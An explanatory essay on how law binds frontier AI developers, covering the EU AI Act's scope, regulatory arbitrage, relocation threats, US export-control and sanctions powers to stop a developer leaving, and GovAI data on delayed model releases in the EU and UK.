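# Regulatory arbitrage and national-security exemptions as limits on binding AI developers by law

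## How a law comes to apply to an AI developer

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, are now subject to several laws written with them in mind. The broadest is the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine companies that breach them since 2 August 2026. California, New York and Illinois have narrower statutes, which mainly require the largest developers to write and publish safety frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a think-tank comparison of these laws, found that no US state law covers as many models or as broad a range of risks and harms as the European rules do. The United States had no federal equivalent when that comparison closed in June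 2026.

These laws bind a company only where they apply, and developers can sometimes arrange where or how they work so that lighter rules apply to them, which lawyers call regulatory arbitrage. States also write national-security exemptions, which take military, defence or national-security activity out of a law's scope. How much these limits matter depends on how far society must rely on law to constrain developers, and many people in and around the industry think it must rely on law almost entirely.

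### The claim that only outside rules bind

The strong form of the claim is that only external regulation (duties that a state imposes and that regulators or courts enforce) can bind a frontier developer. On this view, internal structure (the restraints a company places on itself through its charter, ownership, board, trust, safety policy or terms of use) fails once restraint gets expensive. Toner and McCauley (2024) make a slightly more cautious claim in *AI firms mustn’t govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI’s board*, writing that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

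Part of the pressure comes from competitors, because a developer that holds a model back for more testing loses customers to one that doesn't. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the means of slowing AI development. Fortune (2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They accepted that competition keeps any one company from slowing down alone. Axios (2026) compared this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but all end up worse off if everyone defects. Rivals that agree to slow down together risk breaking US antitrust law. An article in Lawfare explains that a company that pauses on its own raises little antitrust concern because it has made no agreement with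 anyone.

The rest comes from those with a financial stake in the company. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, attributes the danger more to "superstakeholders", the suppliers and employees who hold a stake in future profits, than to ordinary shareholders. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him days later after staff threatened to leave in large numbers for Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI and one of its suppliers.

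This is decent evidence that internal structure can give way under pressure, but weaker evidence for the word "only", because much of it comes from one boardroom fight at one company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also argues that competition can raise standards, because recruits choose a company for some responsible practice and its rivals then copy the practice. Amodei still wants legislation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it proposes to slow.

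Supporters of the argument from competition tend to overlook that law solves the lone developer's problem only if it also covers the developer's rivals. If a rule applies to one company but not another, the first is still at a disadvantage for behaving well. The argument is therefore limited in two ways, because developers can put themselves outside a law's scope and states can exempt the work they want done.

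### What ties a company to a law

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a company, or something it does, to the law of a particular place. For an AI developer, the possible connecting factors are where the company has its seat, where it sells, where people use its output, who its staff and users are, and where its chips are located. Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act, which sets the Act's scope, relies on most of these.

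Laws have traditionally applied to companies established in the lawmaker's territory. Article 2 of the EU AI Act takes this approach with "deployers" (those using an AI system under their own authority, other than for personal purposes), covering any that are established or located in the Union. To avoid the rules, a company would have to move the office that uses the system out of the Union. The Act covers "providers", who develop a system or model and bring it to market under their own name, regardless of where they are based. A Californian developer with no European office is therefore covered if it sells in Europe, as is a French developer that moves abroad but keeps selling there.

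For providers, the law's application depends on "placing on the market", which means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) interpret this broadly to include access through a programming interface, a download, a cloud service, a copy on a customer's own machines, a chatbot on a website and a phone app. A developer that wants to stay out has to close all of these routes and also consider what its customers do. If it supplies a model to a firm outside the EU, and that firm builds the model into a product and sells it in Europe, the Commission treats the original developer as the model's provider unless the developer has excluded the EU market "in a clear and unequivocal way". If the developer has done so, the responsibility passes to the firm that built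 the product.

A company could still try to keep the system abroad and send only the results into Europe. Article 2(1)(c) is meant to prevent this by covering providers and deployers in other countries where the output of their AI system is used in the Union. The European Commission's *Recital 22* page, which reproduces the legislators' reasoning, gives the example of a European firm that contracts work out to a foreign one, which runs a high-risk system on European data and returns the output. To escape this rule, a developer would have to keep its output away from anyone in the EU, but it may not know where its clients forward that output. The wording leaves some room for interpretation, because the article covers output that "is used" in the Union, while the recital refers to output "intended to be used" there. If a client passes a report on to Paris without telling the developer, the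 developer falls under the article's wording but perhaps not under the recital's. Recitals are not binding on their own, though courts use them to interpret the articles.

A law can also apply to a developer because of where its staff work or the citizenship of its staff and users. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that engineers in a foreign developer's European office could count as deployers when they use an internal coding agent. If so, the developer would have to cut off their access to the agent to keep the Act from applying on this basis. On 12 June 2026 the US government issued an export-control directive that, according to CSIS, blocked non-US citizens' access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Moving an office doesn't change employees' citizenship, so to avoid a rule like this the company would have to change whom it hires and serves.

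Article 2(1) of the EU AI Act does not mention chips, so moving a data centre out of Europe does not by itself free a provider that still sells there. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes a US case in which Google, facing claims under an Illinois law on biometric data, argued that the conduct had happened on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, and focused on the Illinois residents who had taken the photographs and uploaded them from Illinois. Location may still help a developer with copyright, because the Act requires model providers to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and it is unsettled whether that law covers training done elsewhere. Hardware matters far more under export controls, which require a government licence before listed goods, software or technology reach foreign countries or persons. To escape these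 controls, a developer has to do without the listed chips or find some already beyond the controlling state's reach.

### Systems and models

The EU AI Act regulates both AI systems and general-purpose AI models, and the connecting factors differ between them. An AI system is the working product or tool. A general-purpose AI model is the trained component inside it, which can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Recital 97 treats a model as an essential part of a system, but one that needs further components, such as a user interface, to become a system. For example, a chatbot is a system, and the trained network behind it is a model. The distinction is not always this clear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) argues that terms from earlier machine learning are a poor fit for today's large language models. AI agents will typically count as both models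 and systems, so both sets of rules apply to them.

| Tie to the EU under Article 2(1) | AI systems | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Placing on the EU market | Covered | Covered |
| Putting into service in the EU, including for the developer's own use | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Use by a deployer in the EU | Covered | Not mentioned |
| Use in the EU of output produced abroad | Covered | Not mentioned |
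| Import or distribution | Covered | Not mentioned |

The right-hand column matters most here because the duties closest to frontier risk apply to models. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (elementary calculations). The provider must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The heavier duties on systems concern particular uses, such as deciding who gets a loan, a job or a medical treatment. On its face, Article 2(1) therefore provides only one way for the safety duties that bear most directly on a frontier developer to apply.

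Recital 97 somewhat widens the Act's reach by also treating a model as placed on the market when its developer builds it into its own system and then puts that system on the market or into service. Pistillo thinks this could cover models that developers use only in-house, since a useful internal model is nearly always part of a system. However, the recital excludes models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to serving third parties and do not affect anyone's rights. The Act also has exemptions for research and for systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

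### Four questions about whether a duty binds

Falling within a law's scope is only the start. A duty binds a developer, in the sense that matters here, to the extent that the answers to four questions are favourable:

1. Does the duty apply to this activity?
2. Can the authority detect a breach?
3. Does a breach cost the developer more than it gains?
4. Can the authority waive the duty when it wants the result?

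Detection under the AI Act relies heavily on developers' own reports. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met, or will meet, the 10²⁵ threshold. If the provider fails to do so, the Commission can still designate the model and impose a fine, but only after someone discovers that the model qualifies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes closing this gap with outside evaluators who have employee-like access inside each company. Anthropic committed to this unilaterally and called on governments to require it of other developers.

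A developer gains from breaking the law when the benefit exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models, against maximum fines of €35 million or 7% of global revenue. For an ordinary firm, those figures make breaking the law a bad risk. A frontier developer's calculation is different because breaking the law would save it time in a race. If the chance of detection were one in ten (an invented figure), even a 7% fine would have an expected cost of 0.7% of a year's revenue. Karpf notes that Anthropic, preparing to go public, has boasted of a $30 trillion addressable market. A company that believes a few months' lead will decide who gets such a market might well risk the fine. A power to block releases changes the calculation, since a developer cannot get past a block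 by paying a fine. Amodei called for such a power in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026.

How firmly a law binds an AI developer depends partly on who can waive it, a question that discussions of AI law often skip. The European Commission promised that, for the first year of the EU's rules on AI models, it would work with companies that had signed its code of practice and would not treat incomplete compliance as a breach of the code. In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* lists later dates for the rules on high-risk systems, two new prohibitions and more enforcement powers. An official can quietly grant leniency like the Commission's, but amending a law takes a legislature and leaves a public record, so a duty that only a legislature can lift is more binding. Officials can also use their discretion to be stricter. In June 2026 the US government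 left pre-release testing of frontier models voluntary, but in the same month it cut off foreigners' access to two of them.

### Breaking a law, avoiding it, and the ground between

A developer breaks the law if it sells a model above the threshold in Europe and never notifies the Commission. It can legitimately avoid the law by never offering the model there, either directly or through customers. Yew and colleagues use the term "avoision" for profitable conduct between the two, which complies with the letter of a law but defeats its purpose.

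Their examples show how fine the distinctions get. A company could run its models outside the EU and give the output to an employee, also outside the EU, who then makes a decision about somebody in Europe. The company would argue that only a human decision reached Europe, not the output of an AI system. Recital 22's aim of preventing circumvention counts against this argument, but it still has some chance. A company could also present a product meant for schools, where the Act's high-risk rules apply, as a general-purpose model that happens to be good at teaching.

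It is unclear how often developers use these strategies. The paper acknowledges that there is little documentation of avoision under the AI Act so far, and it argues largely from precedent. For instance, when the EU began to regulate genetically modified crops, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to produce plants with similar qualities that did not legally count as modified. Such precedents make the strategies plausible but do not show that AI developers use them.

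Each kind of conduct calls for a different remedy. Better detection and bigger fines work against a developer that breaks the law, but not against one that has lawfully left its scope. To reach that developer, legislators have to add a connecting factor, as they did with the rule on output. In disputed cases, nobody knows whether the duty applies until a court decides. The Commission's guidelines on how it intends to enforce the Act are not legally binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Until it rules on an arrangement of this kind, the developer and the Commission each act on their own interpretation.

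## Moving the company or its computers to another jurisdiction

A developer can escape some laws by leaving the place where they apply. It might move its legal seat, staff or data centres, or just carry out a single training run abroad. Each move removes a different link to the jurisdiction, but none ends the developer's sales there, which are the link the EU AI Act mainly relies on to cover companies that make models.

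### Four kinds of move

A company's legal seat is the place where it is incorporated. Moving the seat frees the company from rules that apply only to companies established in the old place, and changes the law governing relations between directors and shareholders, without requiring any staff to move. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, lists Delaware as its state of incorporation and San Francisco as the address of its main offices. If Anthropic reincorporated in Texas, Californian rules about work done in California would still cover its engineers.

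A developer that changes its place of incorporation could weaken the restraints it has placed on itself without escaping any safety statute. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, and Delaware law requires it to balance its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects. A trust elects most of its board through a special class of stock in the Delaware company. Whether a move would weaken these restraints depends on the law of the new jurisdiction.

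A developer can avoid rules that depend on where people work by moving its staff. For example, if the AI Act applies to a foreign developer because it has engineers in a European office, moving them out of Europe would remove that basis for applying it. The developer would have to either persuade those engineers to relocate or replace them, and rules based on citizenship would still apply.

Moving data centres lets a developer avoid the old site's local rules, such as those on power supply and building permits. It also puts the machines beyond the physical reach of the old jurisdiction's police and courts. It does not change the developer's duties as a seller.

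The smallest move a developer can make is to carry out a single training run abroad. It rents computing capacity in another country for a few months and brings home the finished weights, the numbers a model learns in training. This can avoid only a law that applies to the act of training, as copyright law may. It does not avoid the AI Act's 10²⁵ threshold, which does not depend on where the computers are.

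### When a move pays

A move makes financial sense when *C* > *M* + *R*, where *C* is the compliance cost the move saves each year, *M* is the cost of moving, spread over the years that benefit from it, and *R* is the revenue the developer loses each year by moving.

Suppose a developer earns $12 billion a year, two-thirds of it in the United States, and Congress passes a safety law that costs the developer $300 million a year to follow. (These figures are invented, but the revenue split is close to Anthropic's. About a third of the company's 2025 revenue came from outside the US, according to Eastmoney's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese report on its filing.) Leaving the country costs $2 billion, or $200 million a year over ten years. If the law applies only to companies established in the US, the developer can leave and keep selling there, losing perhaps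 $50 million a year from customers who dislike the move. If the law applies to anyone who sells in the US, the developer can escape it only by also giving up its American revenue.

| Invented figures, per year | Law tied to establishment | Law tied to sales |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved (*C*) | $300 million | $300 million |
| Cost of moving (*M*) | $200 million | $200 million |
| Revenue lost (*R*) | $50 million | $8,000 million |
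| Result of moving | Gain of $50 million | Loss of $7,900 million |

The developer loses somewhat less than the full revenue, because it no longer pays to serve those customers. But even if only a quarter of the lost revenue was profit, the second move would cost $2.2 billion a year to save $300 million. A developer willing to give up those sales could also do so without moving anyone.

The result is more sensitive to *C* than it appears from the table. Paperwork costs little for a company of this size, but delays can be expensive. If the law held back a model worth $1 billion a month for three months of every year, *C* would rise to $3.3 billion. Leaving would then be very attractive under the establishment rule but would still lose money under the sales rule. So a legislature worried about developers leaving can remove most of the incentive by tying its law to sales, at least if its market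 is large. A small state with few customers has less protection because *R* is small there.

### Threats to leave, and actual moves

The best-documented threat to move by a frontier developer concerned state oversight of its corporate form. In September 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's leaders had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed the company's plan to become a for-profit. The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* reported that $19 billion in funding was at risk. OpenAI told the San Francisco Chronicle that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). By then the company had nearly 800,000 square feet of property in one San Francisco district, so *M* would have been large.

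Moving OpenAI's headquarters to another state would also probably not have ended the California attorney general's authority over its nonprofit parent unless the assets and the business moved too. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which settled the dispute, notes that the office supervises out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, a Delaware corporation, was already one of these. But California stood to lose thousands of jobs and an economic contribution that the agreement puts at over a billion dollars a year.

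If the threat to leave California had any effect, it was therefore on politicians. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, eventually withdrew it. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI's pledge to stay in California helped clear path* reports, citing the Journal, that Altman told the attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not leave or sue if Bonta blocked the restructuring. On 27 October 2025, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring, subject to conditions, and OpenAI agreed to keep its headquarters in California.

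That promise is subject to the boards' duties under Delaware law. Another clause requires OpenAI to give 21 days' written notice before its nonprofit consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, but it doesn't require Bonta's permission. California got mostly a warning period, though a San Francisco court can enforce the notice requirement.

To work in lobbying, a threat to leave only has to worry an official who would be blamed for losing the company. It can succeed even where *C* is far below *M* + *R*, because the official can't see the developer's figures. A reported discussion of leaving is therefore poor evidence that a law is about to drive anyone out.

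Frontier developers have expanded abroad rather than relocated. *US AI giants are flocking to London. Here's why* (Constantin, 2026) described Anthropic and OpenAI taking record amounts of office space in the city. Britain encouraged Anthropic to expand there while the company was in dispute with the US Defense Department, with proposals ranging from a larger office to a second stock listing, according to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026). Anthropic had about 200 staff in Britain at the time, some 60 of them researchers, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Neither a larger office nor a second listing would change the company's legal seat or put it beyond the reach of US law.

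Austria went further in June 2026, after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's two most advanced models. Its state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, wrote to the European Commission proposing that the EU explore the "strategic establishment and participation of Anthropic within the European Union". Reuters' *Austria urges Europe to host Anthropic following US curbs on AI access* reported that Pröll did not say how this could happen and that Anthropic had not immediately responded. The invitation came from one member state, and Anthropic had not asked for it. The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026) observed that the proposal could have meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or only an arrangement to keep data in Europe.

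A full move to Europe would also be an odd kind of regulatory arbitrage. Anthropic would hope to escape the American executive branch, but it would acquire more ties to the AI Act, since using AI systems itself in its European offices could make it a deployer there.

The best example of an AI company that moved to get round a rule is Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents and is much smaller than any frontier developer. According to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026), Manus raised $75 million in a round led by the American investor Benchmark in May 2025, then closed its offices in China, laid off employees and moved to Singapore. Its parent company reincorporated there, which got it round US restrictions on investing in Chinese AI firms. Meta then agreed to buy Manus for more than $2 billion.

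China's planning agency ordered Meta to undo its purchase of Manus, even though Manus was by then a Singaporean company. Singapore did not object. One of its ministers said that a technology company's home government decides whether it may leave, according to China Economic Review's *Singapore says China did not violate local laws when blocking Meta-Manus deal* (2026). By August 2026 Manus was preparing to operate independently again, according to CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026). Moving to Singapore had got Manus around the American investment rules, which depended on where the company was established, but it did not protect the deal from a former home state that considered the technology its own.

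### Whether a frontier developer could leave the United States

The American government might react in the same way. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a 2026 essay from an AI safety research group, argues that the president could easily stop a frontier developer from leaving and probably would. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. A company that wants to be free of US control has to take its chips, staff, money and intellectual property with it. If it goes on renting American cloud servers, the government can still apply pressure through the cloud provider.
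2. The president can block the export of chips under the Export Administration Regulations, and the transfer of money and other property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Neither step needs a new vote in Congress.
3. The company can't leave secretly. Chip smugglers tend to move a few thousand chips at a time, whereas a frontier developer would have to move millions, along with hundreds or thousands of people. Any bank, shipper or cloud provider that helped would be breaking the law too.
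4. The company can't abandon its American assets and stay competitive. Microsoft, Amazon and Google, its main sources of computing power, have almost all their AI data centres in the US. Chipmakers elsewhere depend on American equipment and software, and major international banks need access to the American market.
5. Officials, Congress and the public would mostly support blocking the move. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan described AI dominance as a "national security imperative".

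The essay predicts the same treatment for a move to an allied country, and notes that the US government has already threatened allies to make them enforce chip restrictions against China.

Congress authorised the Commerce Department's export controls, the Export Administration Regulations, in the Export Control Reform Act. These controls can apply even when nothing is sold, because a company that ships its own chips to its own building abroad is exporting them.

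The department can also tell a single company, in a confidential letter, that a particular export now needs a licence. These "is informed" letters typically deal with specific counterparties that may be involved in weapons programmes, according to Just Security, a law and policy journal. In June 2026 the department used one against Anthropic. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) called the legal authority for doing so plausible, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* called it novel and uncertain.

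Redwood's argument is strongest on chips, which these regulations already cover, and weaker on weights. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the control list, but the Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025. Redwood says moving the intellectual property "would be illegal", but the government would probably have to act first, which it could do quickly by letter. Such a letter might have a stronger legal basis than the June letter because, according to the Harvard Law Review, giving a foreigner the weights is probably a release of technology, while letting a foreigner use a chatbot probably isn't.

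The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the law behind most US sanctions. Once the president declares an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad, the president can freeze property and block transactions in which a foreign country or national has an interest. A developer leaving the United States would have to rent foreign buildings, open foreign accounts and pay foreign suppliers, and the president could forbid all of it. Violating the act can lead to prison.

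This second law has two weak points. First, the threat has to come from abroad, and an American company's decision to leave is a domestic event. Redwood argues that the government has read this condition broadly and that frontier AI leaving US control would probably satisfy it. Second, the Berman Amendment stops the president from using the law to control "informational materials". Harvard Law Review considers it arguable that this exception covers Anthropic's Fable model and its outputs, and a plaintiff suing over the June order has already argued that it does. The law is therefore better suited to stopping transfers of money than transfers of weights. That may be enough, since a developer that has its weights but can't pay its staff or buy chips won't stay at the frontier for long.

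### Routes the two laws leave open

No frontier developer has tried to leave, so Redwood's argument relies on legal texts and predictions about politics. The argument looks convincing for a sudden, complete departure that the president opposes, but other kinds of move are harder to stop.

Gradual growth abroad is the most realistic way for a developer to move. According to a discussion published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that covers AI, a developer might want data centres outside the US because it may get them running sooner and would depend less on one country's politics. This is practical only if building abroad doesn't take much longer. The Biden-era rule on model weights would also have required companies to keep at least half their computing power in the US, but it was rescinded, and the Trump administration has been fairly relaxed about chip exports.

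Redwood expects a backlash even against a slow departure. It distinguishes chip exports, which earn money for American firms and spread American technology, from the loss of a whole company. But a developer that adds one foreign data centre each year, getting a licence each time, gives the government no obvious moment to object. After several years it could have enough capacity abroad to make step 4 of the argument much weaker. It would still need replacement chips, and probably American cloud companies. The Recursive, a European technology site, puts the US share of the world's frontier AI computing power at about three-quarters, and American firms' share of Europe's cloud market at around 70%.

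Companies can move freely between US states. A move from California to Texas exports nothing and need not involve a foreign interest, so neither law applies. Hoodline lists Tesla, Oracle and Chevron among the companies that Texas has attracted with lower taxes and lighter regulation. California can respond only by tying its rules to something other than a company's headquarters, or by bargaining for promises like OpenAI's.

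Another gap is that people could found new firms elsewhere. Redwood concedes that its measures probably wouldn't stop individuals from leaving with their own money. A group of researchers could resign, move to Paris and start a company, provided they left the weights and any controlled technology behind. Redwood doubts that their knowledge alone would be enough for them to catch up.

Capital is also a serious obstacle. An expert interviewed by the German broadcaster DW in March 2026 thought that Anthropic couldn't simply relocate, and that what Europe really needed was a better venture capital system. The Recursive reports that private AI investment in the US is nearly ten times that in the EU. Founding new firms abroad is therefore a slow way to avoid American law, and it moves expertise but not an existing lead.

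The last gap is political, because both laws give the president the power to block a move but neither requires its use. An administration that approved of a move could grant the chip licences and leave the money unrestricted. It is hard to imagine a president letting a leading developer leave entirely, but one might well approve a partial move, such as a large training site in a friendly Gulf state. If a safety law applied only to training on American soil, the work done at that site would fall outside it without any vote to repeal the law.

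### Who can hold a developer, and who wants to regulate it

If Redwood is right, the president has the power to keep a frontier developer in the United States. But frontier safety laws have mostly been passed by other governments, such as the EU, California and New York. California has no export controls and can't stop a company from moving to Texas. The EU has less need to keep developers from moving, because its duties apply to model providers that sell in its market, but it can't control whether the US government lets a developer leave or cuts off its foreign customers.

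The federal government is in the best position to regulate without driving companies away, but as of June 2026 it had no frontier safety statute. Federal legislators could discount a warning that such a law would send American developers overseas, since the president could block the move. California legislators can't dismiss a threat to leave so easily. Federal legislators would still have to answer the separate argument that strict rules help foreign rivals, which concerns competition between governments.

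The president can also stop a company from leaving for reasons unrelated to safety. Redwood's essay lists abuse of government power as one reason a developer might want to leave. It also says that blocking a departure is much easier than nationalising the company, because a president can't seize private property without Congress, and the parts of the Defense Production Act that would have allowed it have expired. A developer could therefore remain a private company, with its own board and safety policy, and still be unable to move when the government objects to that policy.

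## Withholding or delaying a model in a regulated market

A developer can avoid a law tied to sales by not selling in the regulated market, though moving its offices won't help. Milder options include launching a model later there than elsewhere, or selling a different version there. The cheapest option depends largely on how much of the model the developer would have to change to comply.

### Comply everywhere, adapt, delay or stay out

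*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) splits the decision into two steps. A company first decides whether the market is still worth serving under the new rules. If it is, the company chooses between selling one compliant version everywhere and keeping a separate version for customers elsewhere. A company can also delay the first decision by launching in other markets and taking on the compliance costs later, perhaps once regulators have clarified the requirements.

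If the company sells one version everywhere, the law also protects people in countries whose own legislators never passed it. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the Brussels effect when the strict market is the EU. It happened with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which took effect in 2018. According to a count that Siegmann and Anderljung cite, 58% of popular websites gave American users the GDPR rights to have their data erased and to take it elsewhere.

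Bradford gives five conditions for the Brussels Effect. The market must be large, and its regulators need the skill and resources to enforce their rules. The rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. They must also apply to something that can't easily leave the jurisdiction, such as consumers, rather than capital, which often can. Making two versions of a product must cost more than selling the compliant one everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU has at least 15% of the world AI market, based on its shares of AI spending, software sales and economic output.

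They express the last condition as a comparison of profits outside the EU. Rearranged, the condition is that a company will sell the compliant version worldwide if *L* + *V* < *D*. *L* is the revenue it loses outside the EU because customers there like the compliant version less, and *V* is the extra cost of serving those customers under EU rules. *D* is the cost of maintaining a second version, which includes distinguishing European customers from others and meeting other countries' rules separately.

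The size of *D* depends on when in development the two versions split, or "fork". Tesla forked late when it used a software update to cut back its Autopilot feature in Europe after a 2018 change in driver-assistance rules, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged. Adding a label that tells Europeans they are talking to a chatbot is about as easy. But if a law restricts the training data, the developer may have to train a second model. Sorting customers by location is cheap by comparison, since Siegmann and Anderljung expect regulators to accept a good-faith check such as looking at a user's internet address.

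On this reasoning, the AI Act's duties for the most powerful models should mostly lead developers to offer one version worldwide. A developer tests a given set of weights for dangerous capabilities only once, and the results are valid in every country. It also has to protect the weights from theft everywhere, because a thief needs only one copy. Filters that refuse dangerous requests are an exception, because a developer can switch them on for European accounts alone. The Brussels effect should therefore be stronger for testing and security than for limits on what users can do.

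California can have the same influence inside the United States. Josephson's *A California Effect For Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires warnings on products containing chemicals that cause cancer or birth defects. Companies could stop selling in California, label only the goods going there, or label everything. Many labelled everything, because one extra machine on the assembly line costs less than a second line.

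Josephson put the chance of a California effect at about 80% for privacy rules on training data, because developers can't tell which people in a huge dataset are Californian. Josephson also estimated 80% for rules modelled on the EU's, but only 20% for rules triggered by the amount of computation used in training. A developer could avoid a computation threshold by giving Californians a copy of the model saved earlier in training, and Josephson saw little public appetite for such rules.

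The doubt about public appetite looks weaker now. California's governor signed SB 53, a frontier AI law, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to eTrade for all, a trade and development site. The law requires companies to publish a safety framework, which they can hardly do for Californians only.

The Brussels effect applies to companies that have decided to stay in the strict market. If separate versions of a model would have to diverge early in development, building two is expensive, and one global version becomes more attractive. But staying in the strict market also becomes more expensive, so the same rule can lead one company to comply worldwide and another to delay its release there.

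### How often developers have held models back

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute, has measured how often developers delay or withhold models. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, released in June 2026, covers 375 releases of large language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. GovAI compared access in the EU and the UK with access in the US, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or non-release.

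They found that 11% of the releases came late to the EU or never arrived, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta had the highest rates of the four companies, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

Europeans have rarely had to wait for the best model available. GovAI tracked which model ranked highest over time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Britain never had to wait for the top model, and the EU waited only once, for 71 days, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European developers could still build on that model through its programming interface from the same day as Americans.

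The study counts 68 cases of delay or non-release and tentatively attributes 56 of them mainly to regulation. Another nine had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product. Of the 375 releases, 11% and 7% are about 41 and 26, so the total of 68 seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. If so, regulation was the main reason that between 8% and 11% of releases were delayed or not released in the EU.

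Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers had trained on personal data. Models that handle images, audio or live video faced more difficulties than text models. This fits the point about early forks, since a developer can't easily remove Europeans' data from a finished model. It can delay the launch until it has a legal basis for using the data, or not launch.

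The EU and Britain have broadly similar data protection laws, but companies withhold or delay models more often in the EU. Market size doesn't explain the difference, since Britain is the smaller market. GovAI attributes it to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. Companies seem to delay partly because they don't know what a rule requires, and a regulator can fix that without weakening the rule.

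GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked any release, although commentators had earlier blamed it for doing so. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), the reasons then being given for holding back products were the AI Act for OpenAI, the GDPR for Meta, and the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest platforms use their power, for Apple. Fortune (2025) listed OpenAI's Sora, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and products from Meta and Apple as held back by European law in general.

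The finding that the AI Act did not delay releases applies only to a period when the Act was barely in use. The Act's duties for model makers applied during ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers cautioned that enforcement could create barriers later.

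Assigning causes from public sources also takes judgement, and the companies supply much of the public record. They have a reason to blame a delay on a law rather than a shortage of chips, because blaming the law puts pressure on legislators and admitting the shortage makes them look unprepared. The count of 56 may therefore be somewhat too high. The study also doesn't show how often companies changed a model to suit Europe, because it counts only delays and non-releases.

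Apple, which the study doesn't cover, is a current example of the problem with motives. In *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, Stan (2026) reported in June that Apple was keeping its Siri AI feature off iPhones and iPads in the EU, with no release date. Apple said that EU regulators had rejected all its proposals for complying with the Digital Markets Act. This is Apple's own account of the negotiation, and withholding the feature strengthens its bargaining position.

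Delays and non-releases have generally become less common. In the first five months of 2026, GovAI found no case of a company releasing a model publicly in the US and holding it back from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests this is because companies have better compliance departments and more reason to sell widely, and because regulators have clarified the data protection rules. Markeviciute's *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* presented GovAI's study as evidence that those rules are "stalling AI adoption". This overstates the finding, because the study measured release dates rather than adoption, and the delays had stopped by 2026.

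Some models were unavailable to the general public in 2026 for other reasons. Developers released a few, including GPT 5.5 Cyber and Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI thinks American security concerns may now limit European access more than European regulation does.

### Fines and the power to restrict a model

A developer that stays in the EU also has to account for the AI Act's penalties. The European Commission's *Article 101* page lists the maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is well below the 7% ceiling for the Act's most serious breaches. The €15 million figure applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million.

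The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks its duties under the Act, gives misleading information, refuses access for an evaluation or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. It must weigh how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and must hear the provider first. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

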